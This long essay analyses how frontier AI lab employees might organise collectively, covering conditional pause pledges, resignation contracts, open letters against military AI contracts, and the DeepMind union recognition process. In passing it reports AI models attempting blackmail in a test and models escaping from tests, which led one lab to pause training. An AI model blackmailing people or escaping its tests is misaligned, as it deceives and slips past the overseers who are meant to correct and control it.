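*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from 2026, applies the idea across companies. Researchers would promise to walk away from work that advances AI models for a minimum number of months if enough employees at each frontier lab made the same promise. The proposal doesn't specify how many months or how many employees. Researchers could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out without authorisation, or keep coming to work but do only safety research. The proposal is modelled on a moratorium in synthetic biology, where researchers voluntarily stopped work towards "mirror life" because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

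The plan begins with a survey that would ask lab employees whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what was stopping them. Because the answers could endanger people's jobs, an ethics board would probably have to approve the survey, so the organisers would need a university or a similar partner.

If some version looked popular enough, the organisers would build a secure website. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, and the site would keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. Meanwhile, it would publish a tally for each company under a label such as "Org A". The tallies would show the public how many researchers were prepared to make a sacrifice, and give signers some warning that they might soon have to make it. The author's first list of companies was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.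 It was unclear whether Chinese researchers would be able to take part, or whether Western ones would sign without them.

The author thought the pledge would be useful even if it failed, because a low count would undermine the argument that the industry can regulate itself. That is doubtful, since a company could just as easily cite the low count as proof that its researchers aren't very worried.

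Another proposal from 2026 is a shared contract under which many employees would agree to resign if their company crossed the same written red lines. It addresses a familiar problem in which a researcher joins a lab because of its safety promises, privately decides what would be unacceptable, and then finds that threatening to leave has no effect when the company breaks its promises. Employees would all sign one text, because an employer can more easily ignore hundreds of slightly different promises. A third party would keep the names and tell the employer only how many people had signed. It might also decide whether the company had crossed a line.

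Unlike the pledge, which depends on what other researchers do, the contract depends on what the employer does. If it works, nobody has to resign, because management sees how many people have signed and avoids doing what would make them leave. But the proposal sets no minimum number of signers, so the first person to sign would have promised to leave even if nobody else did. This brings back the assurance problem. A clause that made the contract binding only after, say, 50 signatures would fix this.

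Nobody seems to have put either plan into practice by December 2026. The person who proposed the pledge could not lead it and offered it to anyone who would. The contract's proposer suspected it was naive. The closest precedent came in 2023, when OpenAI staff threatened to leave with their dismissed chief executive, but that dispute was about who should run the company.

Some of what is needed already exists. Spartacus, the company behind *an online platform to solve collective action and coordination problems*, runs conditional campaigns that reveal participants' names only if the campaign reaches its goal. A job advertisement reproduced in *spartacus app* mentions successful pilots with unions and AI safety organisations but doesn't identify them. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was already helping employees and looking into ways to organise them, according to *AI Company Employees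 Should Unionize* (2026).

### Setting the threshold

A threshold has to be high enough to protect the people on the list and to make their action matter. If 15 names were enough to deter the company from firing anyone but the project could continue without 15 engineers, the pledge would expose people to risk for nothing. Cashman's model covers only the first requirement, protecting signers. It also shows that a higher threshold is safer for them but harder to reach.

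When several labs are involved, the organisers must also decide how the required signatures should be distributed among them. Seven labs might have 400, 300, 250, 120, 90, 60 and 0 signers. A rule requiring 100 at every lab would not be met, even though 1,220 people had signed. A rule requiring 1,000 in total and at least 100 at four labs would be met, but most work at the other three would continue.

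Staff at one lab may think that their employer is more responsible than its competitors and that stopping would hand the lead to a worse lab. A pledge that binds only when every lab takes part addresses this concern, but it gives a veto to the lab whose staff worry least. A commenter on the seven-lab proposal estimated that the less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people at xAI to join. The proposal's author agreed that these labs were close behind. A shorter pause could work with fewer labs.

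A smaller deal, between staff at two companies, is also possible. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI wants to build a type of model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise do it first. Organised staff at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If so, both groups could refuse, and neither company would need to fear that the other would build it first. Two groups can find this out with a phone call, whereas staff at seven labs need a website and a good deal of trust. But the article's author acknowledges that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model, and thought the deal might be on the edge of legality. Companies that make conditional promises to one another face separate legal problems.

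### Keeping the names secret

Organisers need to know that signers work at the labs, or anyone could inflate the count. They could check by emailing signers at their work addresses, but employers can read mail on their own servers. The seven-lab pledge's author doubted that any way of verifying a work address was free of risk.

Cashman suggests separating the proof of employment from the pledge. A registrar checks people's jobs and gives each of them a digital credential before any campaign exists, so getting one doesn't reveal whether a person will sign anything. When a pledge opens, a signer uses the credential to prove eligibility without giving a name, and the system rejects a second signature from the same credential. This works best if many people who will never sign also register. If only discontented workers register, a leaked list of credentials could reveal who they are.

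Someone must then hold the signatures. A law firm could do it, but signers would have to trust one organisation not to read, lose or hand over the list. Encrypted escrow spreads that trust among several parties. The best-known model is Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, which keeps each report encrypted until enough people have named the same attacker and only then notifies a lawyer.

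For a pledge, five trustees could each hold part of a key, and opening the list would take any three parts. The list would then stay secret even if two trustees were dishonest, and could still be opened if two disappeared. Three trustees acting together could leak the list or prevent it from being opened, so the organisers should choose trustees with little reason to help one another. If the pledge fails, the trustees destroy their parts of the key. Cashman cites working prototypes of similar systems but says that a complete one would still have to be built and audited.

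Encryption does not hide the campaign itself. Cashman distinguishes between keeping names private after a failure and keeping the whole attempt private. The seven-lab pledge cannot keep the attempt private, because its tallies are public. The tallies would encourage people who are waiting for others to sign, but they would also show a company when to start offering bonuses. Small tallies are also risky, because if "Org F" has two signers, its managers may be able to guess who they are. One compromise is to publish a tally only after it passes a set level, perhaps half the threshold.

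### Ways out, time limits and red lines

People will sign more readily if they can change their minds. Under the seven-lab proposal, signers could withdraw if their circumstances changed, and would have to withdraw if they left their lab. But unlimited withdrawal makes the final count unreliable. The organisers could let people withdraw freely until the pledge reaches its threshold, then give signers a week to confirm in private. They would publish the names only if enough people confirmed.

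A pledge also needs an end date. Signers change jobs, and a promise made before a product launch may make little sense a year later. AI researchers have another reason to hurry because they are trying to automate their own work. Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that they will lose their leverage if AI systems can fully take over research, though he doubted this would happen in 2026. If a pledge takes three years to collect its last signatures, the company may no longer need the people threatening to leave. With a six-month term, signers could renew if the cause still mattered, and the trustees would delete the names of those who didn't renew.

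The trigger for the seven-lab pledge is a count, which a computer can check, but the resignation contract needs somebody to interpret events. If the contract said "the company must not race towards superhuman AI", managers could deny almost indefinitely that they were racing. A more precise line might be "the company must not release a new frontier model before an outside evaluator has published its test results". Anyone could check whether the results had come out first, but managers could call the next model an update and release it without a test.

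A mixed rule might close some of these gaps. The contract could name specific acts and let a panel of three outsiders decide whether the company had done the same thing under another name. The employer would call the panel biased, so the signers should choose its members before any dispute.

The seriousness of a red line matters as much as its wording. The proposer of the contract pointed out that nobody would give up millions of dollars in unvested shares because a model had attempted some blackmail in a test, so management would not believe a threat to resign over it. But if the red line is a real catastrophe, resigning after the company has crossed it may be pointless.

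### When the pledge comes due

Many campaigns would never get that far. A failed pledge does signers little harm if their names stay secret, but it can discourage the next attempt. People who see that a public tally stalled at 12 may conclude that nobody cares, when the threshold was too high or the website looked unsafe. This is Granovetter's problem again, and a good reason to survey people before setting the threshold. Organisers could ask each person how many colleagues they would want to see sign first, and look for gaps in the answers.

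Signers may also fail to act. A court is very unlikely to make anyone resign, and a researcher whose shares vest in three months has a strong reason to wait. Cashman's arithmetic for people who sign and then publicly disown the statement applies equally well to people who just keep quiet. Suppose a pledge needs 25 engineers to act, and five signers are certain to do so. If a third of the other signers may back out, the threshold should be 35, because the five plus two-thirds of the other 30 makes 25. If half the others may back out, it should be 45, which is nearly the whole team of 50.

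Visa holders have more to lose than most, so the organisers should expect some to drop out for reasons other than a lack of conviction. A pause of a few months is a smaller sacrifice for everyone than resigning. For the resignation contract, the trustees could hold signed letters and deliver them together. This would be closer to how crowdfunding holds money, though an employer could still persuade people to withdraw their letters the next morning.

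Colleagues who oppose a pause can also make one less likely. An older post, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, considers a pause called by management. Its author, who admitted knowing almost nothing about how labs govern themselves, expected some of the people who train frontier models to be angry and to take their skills and inside knowledge to labs that had not paused. A company that foresaw this would have a strong reason never to pause.

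The same could happen when employees call the pause. If 25 of the 50 engineers stopped work for six months, the company would lose 150 person-months. If five of the others then left to spend a year at a rival, the company would lose another 60 to the rival. The two companies together would still do 150 person-months less work than planned, but the rival would do more of the remaining work, and it might be the lab the signers trusted least. Agreements with the rival's staff would help only if the rival could not easily hire other people to do their work.

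The older post recommends warning staff early, finding them other projects or paid leave, and agreeing with other labs to pause together. One commenter added that labs should pay people mainly in cash, because shares lose much of their value if the company stops advancing its models. Another suggestion was to give every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if the lab paused. Most of these measures need management's cooperation, which a staff pledge may not have.

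## Open letters and petitions, and what followed them

Signing an open letter is a much smaller commitment than pledging to stop work. Signers make a public request and carry on with their jobs, and nobody has to wait until enough others have joined. This makes letters easy to organise, but also easy for managers to ignore.

A letter can show staff how many colleagues share their view. In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept terms that Anthropic had refused, employees of both companies signed the letter "We Will Not Be Divided". They believed that officials were trying to make each company afraid that its rival would yield. The tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The two companies faced the same assurance problem as the two engineers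 discussed earlier.

Outsiders can also learn from a letter, because staff usually know more than the public about what a company is building. A reader who occasionally talks to policymakers called such letters very useful in a comment on *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). The reader said that officials know they can't judge the technology themselves, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting. In the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, current and former lab employees asked for more freedom to give such warnings.

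Managers may take a letter as a sign that some signers will go further later, for example by resigning. How seriously they take it depends on experience. During the dispute over Project Maven in 2018, the news site Firstpost reported more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations, or about one for every 350 signatures. A manager who expected the same ratio from a letter with 600 names would expect to lose about two people.

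### Reading a list of names

The share of staff who signed is an obvious first measure, though all the shares are approximate. Axios put Alphabet's workforce at nearly 200,000, and the company reported about 85,000 employees in spring 2018. For the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", Mowshowitz quotes a count by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, who searched the list of signatories for company names and took staff numbers from LinkedIn.

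| Letter | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, against Maven, 2018 | 4,600 | 85,000 | 5.4% |
| OpenAI, to bring back Sam Altman, 2023 | Over 700 | 770 | Over 90% |
| Google, "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | 800 | 200,000 | 0.4% |
| Google, against classified work, 2026 | 600 | 200,000 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic, "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |

OpenAI's board took Altman back within days. Nearly all the company's employees had signed the letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so the threat was credible and easy to carry out. No other letter in the table had nearly as much leverage.

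The share of staff who signed also depends on which workforce is counted, since most of Alphabet's employees have nothing to do with AI. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reported that two-fifths of the first 560 people to sign the letter against classified work were in the AI division. If that division is Google DeepMind, which had about 10,000 staff by Trask's count, roughly 2% of the people closest to the technology had signed. One organiser claimed there was "almost total consensus" in DeepMind against the deal. The signatures could not prove this, but it may have been true, since many people who agree with a letter never see it or are afraid to sign it.

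The number of signatures on a letter means little if anybody can add a name. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" checked that signers worked where they said they did but let them stay anonymous in public, so outsiders have to trust the organisers. The share of signers who stay anonymous also roughly indicates how risky people think signing is. About a third of the signers of the letter against classified work withheld their names, for fear of retaliation according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

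A signature is better evidence of conviction when signing is risky. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", he removed most of the risk for his staff, which may help explain their high share. Meta's employees were in a different position, because their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained the same day that rival labs' discourse was full of "doom", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. A signer's seniority is ambiguous evidence for a similar reason. A vice-president who signs against the company's wishes is a serious problem for it, but if the chief executive signs too, the letter is probably no longer a protest against the company.

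A precise demand makes it easier to tell whether a company's answer meets it. The signers of the letter against classified work asked Google to refuse all such work. A Google spokesperson later told Reuters that the company still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (*Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, 2026). This answer clearly fell short of the signers' demand.

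### The Maven petition and the AI Principles

Google signed its Maven contract in September 2017, as part of a push by Diane Greene, then head of its cloud business, to sell more to the government. Many employees found out only months later. They wrote in a petition to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war" (quoted in Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). The petition had about 3,000 names when it became public in early April 2018, and more than 4,600 by the start of June.

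Executives at first defended the contract, saying that the Pentagon was using Google's tools for non-offensive tasks and that they would help save lives. But on 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Greene also promised not to pursue similar contracts, according to an email to the signers that Bloomberg obtained (*Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts*, 2018).

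A week later Google published its AI Principles, which banned weapons, including any technology whose main purpose was to injure people. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. The petition had named only one contract, worth a few million dollars, but the principles that came out of the dispute helped keep Google out of this much larger one.

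Conditions in 2018 favoured the staff. Maven brought in very little money by Google's standards, about one employee in 20 had signed, and the company was competing hard for engineers.

### How Google came back

In December 2022, Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google's AI Principles still banned weapons work, but the ban did not keep the company out of all military work. In February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from the principles. Demis Hassabis said that the world had changed since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, that several companies now offered frontier models and that American firms had a duty to help defend the country.

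After that, Google quickly expanded its work with the Pentagon. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched an internal AI platform that ran on Gemini. Thubron's *Google isn't backing away from Pentagon AI work, it's doubling down* reports that another executive told a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026 that Google was "leaning more" into national security work. By March, Google was providing a Pentagon workforce of three million with Gemini agents for unclassified tasks, and on 27 April it signed the contract for classified work.

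Google had also made it harder for staff to organise. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), an engineer who resigned over Maven said the company afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She thought layoffs had weakened staff too.

The petition still had some effect on the Pentagon after the principles had gone. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven under pressure from its employees. This distrust made staff protest a commercial problem for Google years later, though it did not keep the company out of the Pentagon. It may even have worked against the staff who objected in 2026, because Google was in a poor position to ask for limits while it had to prove its reliability.

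### Two letters against the Pentagon's terms

"We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to stand together in refusing to let their models be used for mass surveillance inside the United States or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* gives the full wording. By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed. The total later reached almost 1,000, with roughly 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

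OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, as the letter was spreading. By then staff at the two companies knew much better where their colleagues stood, but executives made the decision, and they had promised one another nothing. The letter contained no conditional pledge, and nobody had said what they would do if either company signed a deal.

The signers did see some results. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and Thubron reports that OpenAI agreed changes that explicitly prohibited using its systems to spy on Americans. Customers had also boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee had resigned, so it is impossible to tell how much the letter contributed. The concession also came after OpenAI had signed the deal, when it had less bargaining power.

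In March, some of the same people signed the court brief supporting Anthropic. On 27 April, Google staff sent Pichai the letter against classified work. They argued that Google could not monitor or limit what the military did with its models on isolated networks, so the company could avoid harmful uses only by refusing all classified work. Quartz reported that they also wanted full disclosure of existing Pentagon contracts and a permanent ethics board that included employees. At least 18 of the signers were senior staff.

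Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported the letter shortly after noon that day in Washington. Google signed the contract at 4 p.m., according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The negotiations must have been nearly complete by the time Pichai received the letter. The January staff meeting would have been a better time to start collecting signatures, although the organisers may have needed news of an actual deal to persuade people to sign.

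A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had around 1,000 signatures by early May, and that some colleagues had never heard of it because Google had not announced the contract internally. Google agreed to none of the demands. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had signed the letter, resigned from DeepMind in October over its military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

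### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of frontier labs published a different kind of letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 names on 2 August, and the list had grown to 1,376 by 12 August. Deseret News (2026) reported that at least a quarter of the signers were anonymous.

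The signers warned that labs might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone down. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't say what the tools should be, but one obvious candidate is a way to verify that a rival who has agreed to slow down has done so.

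The letter's signatories did not ask any lab to slow down immediately. Many people missed this. Deseret News, for example, described the letter as a request to slow AI development until humans could be sure of controlling it.

Mowshowitz thinks the careful wording is why so many people signed. Someone who believed a slowdown was premature could still support preparing for one. "Pace" sounded milder than "pause" or "stop", and "emerging risks" could cover anything from hacking to human extinction. The letter also referred to the government's existing work on monitoring new models, which made the request easier for the White House to accept.

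The same features made the letter easy for companies to support, since none of them had to give anything up. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Amodei and Meta's chief scientist signed it. The companies may also have had commercial reasons to want common rules. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models without clear rules, and had kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks. Axios reported Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, so the letter could put pressure on the government but hardly on OpenAI.

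### What critics said and what Washington did

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies could just stop. A lab can evidently stop for a while, since Altman said that OpenAI had paused model training after its models' escape that summer. But one lab acting alone cannot make its rivals stop, which was the signers' main concern.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. The signers had asked for an international effort for this reason, but they offered no plan for persuading China to join. Others suspected that the big labs wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replied that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. That is a good defence of the signers, but sincere people can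 still support a rule that happens to benefit their employer.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the letter progress but complained that its authors had played down the danger. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research "accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with Soares on the substance but thought that many fewer people would have signed a letter containing the word "stop".

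Four days before "Pacing the Frontier", Microsoft had organised an industry letter to Washington in favour of open weights (model parameters that anyone can download). Its 235 corporate signatories later included OpenAI. A company could support both letters without strictly contradicting itself, but a slowdown would be much harder to enforce if anyone could download the most advanced models.

In early August the government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Little of this can be credited to the letter, because its writers had already referred to such work. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei called on companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. Ten members of the House of Representatives from both parties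 asked its leaders for AI legislation. They based their case on models escaping from tests, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The escapes, the resignation and the letter all gave reasons for caution, so their effects are hard to separate.

President Trump dismissed the alarm, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned that hurried regulation would let China win the race. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, told the companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Executives met Trump and Johnson at the White House on 29 September, but Johnson promised only "steady hands", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

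At the end of November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* was still setting out the laws he wanted. The government does not appear to have started the international effort the signers had requested four months earlier.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

No Azure for Apartheid, a group of Microsoft employees named after the company's cloud service, Azure, began campaigning in 2024 for Microsoft to end its contracts with the Israeli military. The group circulated a petition and interrupted company events. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

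On 6 August, the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of phone calls made by huge numbers of Palestinians. Microsoft ordered a new review. Later that month, protesters occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, and the company fired some of those involved. On 25 September, Smith told staff that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story and that Microsoft had therefore switched off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

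Smith acknowledged the newspaper's reporting, which drew on sources with information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy promises to customers. The staff campaign had not been able to prove such a specific breach, but the protesters had kept attention on the subject for more than a year and made it more embarrassing for Microsoft to respond to the story with another inconclusive review. The reporting and the protests probably both mattered, though the timing suggests that the reporting mattered more.

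Microsoft could act because its standard terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians and it still controlled the service. Google kept much less control under its classified contract, which gave it no veto over lawful uses. If a newspaper exposed a similar use of Gemini, Google's staff could not simply ask the company to enforce its terms.

Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, so the campaign got much less than it had demanded. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

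### Did it work?

In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan studied a decade of worker action over AI. They divide the handling of a harm into three stages: someone identifies it, someone with authority decides whether to act, and the organisation responds. They also distinguish three grounds on which workers claim a say over an AI system: it affects them, it is the product of their labour, or they know it first-hand.

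These stages help show where a campaign failed. Google's staff clearly identified the risk of classified work in April 2026, but they had no part in the decision. An ethics board with employees on it would have given them one, so the demand for a board might have been worth more in the long run than the refusal of a single contract. Microsoft's staff had difficulty identifying the risk until journalists found the evidence.

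Judging a protest's effect still requires comparing the organisation's response with what would have happened without the protest. The evidence that the Maven petition made a difference is fairly strong. Executives were defending the contract in the spring but gave it up in June, and no other event explains the change as well. The voluntary review of August 2026 can't be credited to protest in the same way, because the government was already working on it.

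After Google's contract ended in 2019, another company maintained Google's algorithms for the Maven team, and the military kept using them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) takes this account from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Palantir, which had begun working on Maven in 2018, became its main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, and that the software helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

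Whether the staff succeeded depends on what they wanted. They kept Google out of such work for several years, and the bans in the AI Principles lasted six years and eight months, but they did not keep AI out of drone warfare.

Greene thinks they made things worse. In an article quoted by SAN's *Some AI companies have ethics, but those ethics might not matter*, she says that Google was analysing old footage for purposes such as finding landmines, and that later contractors added the offensive targeting that Google's contract had excluded. She was responsible for that contract, so she has an interest in this version. But even if she is right, Google might not have been able to keep that limit. Anthropic tried to keep its own limits in 2026, and the Pentagon responded by cancelling its contracts.

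The protest may also have slowed the military down. In 2021 an American drone strike, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. This is speculative. Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, according to Kraus, and faster targeting can also lead an army to attack more often. But if the team member is right, the delay counts against Greene's other argument, that refusing to take part "doesn't change the outcome". The refusal would have changed the outcome for the worse, though people who wanted more time before armies relied on such systems would count the delay as a success.

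## Forming a union and bargaining over how AI is used

Managers can ignore a petition, but they have a legal duty to negotiate with a recognised union. A union is recognised when the employer accepts, voluntarily or by legal order, that it bargains for a defined group of staff, called the bargaining unit. No frontier lab had a recognised union when staff at Google DeepMind in London asked for one in May 2026. A developer quoted in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) said managers had ignored two petitions with hundreds of names each and given only "non-answers" at staff meetings. The developer hoped a union could raise the same concerns in formal negotiations.

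The campaign began in February 2025, after Alphabet dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, according to a WIRED report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). In early May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed a request for recognition. DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The CWU said "unprecedented numbers" were joining but gave no figure, so the 98% is very weak evidence of what the rest of the office wanted.

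The members wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that they also asked for an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds.

### The request and the talks

In England, Scotland and Wales, a union seeking recognition first writes to the employer, naming the bargaining unit. The employer then has 10 working days to reply. If it refuses or doesn't answer, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal that can order recognition. If the employer offers to negotiate, the two sides get another 20 working days, which they can agree to extend.

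According to the committee's guide, *Statutory Recognition*, an employer that is willing to negotiate can at this stage propose bringing in Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. A union that rejects this proposal, or takes more than 10 working days to answer, can't then apply to the committee. In practice the union has to accept, even if it suspects that the employer is stalling.

In a letter to the CWU on 19 May, Google declined to recognise the CWU and Unite, the other union involved, but offered to meet them through Acas. Reuters noted that the offer delayed any attempt to force recognition. The basic period for talks would have ended in mid-June, but the unions did not apply to the committee until 12 November, after nearly six months without an agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to its human resources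 staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

### Which rules apply to the November application

The delay helped the unions in one way, because Parliament had made recognition easier to win. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a notice on the government's website, lists two changes that took effect on 6 April 2026. Unions no longer have to show that most people in the bargaining unit are likely to support recognition. If the matter goes to a ballot, they need only a majority of the votes cast. Before April, at least 40% of everyone in the unit also had to vote yes.

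The first change saves organisers a good deal of work. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked staff to sign because the unions then had to prove majority support. It promised that Google would not see the names. Under the new rules, union members need only make up 10% of the unit. Ministers can lower that to 2% by regulation, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

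The current version of the committee's guide covers applications received from 30 October 2026, so it applies to DeepMind's. These are the main stages:

| Stage | Working days allowed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 10 | The committee checks that 10% of the unit are members and that no other union already bargains for any of them |
| Talks on the bargaining unit | 20 | The two sides try to agree on who is in it |
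| Decision on the bargaining unit | 10 | If they can't agree, the committee decides |
| Notice of a ballot | 10 | The union can still withdraw |
| Ballot | 20 | An independent body runs a secret vote |

If DeepMind and the unions disagreed about the bargaining unit and each stage took its full time, voting would end in late February 2027. It could end by mid-January if they agreed on the unit at once. But the Central Arbitration Committee can extend most of these limits, and some cases take much longer. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the committee turned it down in its *Recognition Decision* (2026), dated 1 June 2026.

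An application for recognition can fail before anyone votes if the bargaining unit is too large. WIRED put DeepMind's unit at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, whereas *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200. The unions would need 10% of the unit as members, which is 100 people by the first figure and 120 by the second. Suppose they had 150 members in a unit of 1,200, or 12.5%. If the committee ruled that the right unit was 1,600 people, their share would fall to 9.4% and the application would fail. An employer can't bring this about just by proposing a different unit, because the committee must first consider whether the union's choice is appropriate. The most important criterion is whether the unit is compatible with effective management.

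The committee, like the organisers of a secret pledge, has to count supporters without revealing who they are. A case manager compares the union's list of members with the employer's list of staff and reports only the totals. The union should leave names out of its application because the employer receives a copy.

Only people who were in the unit on the day of the application can vote, so a company can't change the result by hiring more staff or moving people in.

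### The point of no return

A union can withdraw without penalty until the committee accepts its application. If it withdraws or loses after that, it can't apply again for substantially the same unit for three years. If DeepMind's staff voted no in early 2027, the same unions could not try again until 2030. That is a long time in AI, and employees who support the union told Steinhorn that they wanted to organise before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too.

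After acceptance, the union also has five working days to ask for meetings with staff and for an independent person to post its leaflets to their homes at the union's expense. The committee can't extend this deadline. From acceptance onwards, neither side may threaten people or pay them to vote a particular way. If the employer disobeys an order to remedy such a breach, the committee can grant recognition without a ballot.

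Unions without recognition now also have a right to seek access to workplaces. Kelly (2026) reports in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* that Prospect, another union, made an access agreement with Google in the autumn of 2026. It covers about 7,000 staff but not DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, which relays a Guardian report. Prospect can hold meetings and recruit members in Google's offices, but Google has no duty to negotiate with it.

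### Counting the votes

If more than half the people in a unit belong to the union, the committee normally orders recognition without a ballot. In a unit of 1,200, this would take 601 members. The organisers at DeepMind expect a ballot, and the number of votes they need depends on turnout.

| Turnout in a unit of 1,200 | Votes cast | Yes votes needed now | Yes votes needed under the 40% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
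| 30% | 360 | 181 | 480 (impossible) |
| 50% | 600 | 301 | 480 |
| 80% | 960 | 481 | 481 |
| 93% | 1,116 | 559 | 559 |

In a unit of 1,000 with 50% turnout, a union now needs 251 votes to win. Under the old rule it would have needed 400, or four out of every five votes cast. The old rule made no difference once turnout reached about 80%. Below that, it gave opponents a reason to stay at home, because an abstention hurt the union as much as a no vote. Now only the votes cast decide the result.

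A union that won with 301 votes would have the explicit support of a quarter of the unit and would bargain for all of it. Colleagues who dislike the union's politics could reasonably object. Its supporters could answer that everyone had a vote and that nobody has to join. A narrow win on a low turnout would also weaken the union in bargaining, because managers would doubt that many staff would act if talks failed. The two union supporters Steinhorn interviewed hoped that more than half the office would vote.

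### What Google would have to discuss

After a win, the union and the company would have 30 working days to agree on a bargaining procedure, and another 20 with the committee's help. If they still disagreed, the committee would impose one. A court can make the company follow that procedure, but can't make it accept the union's proposals.

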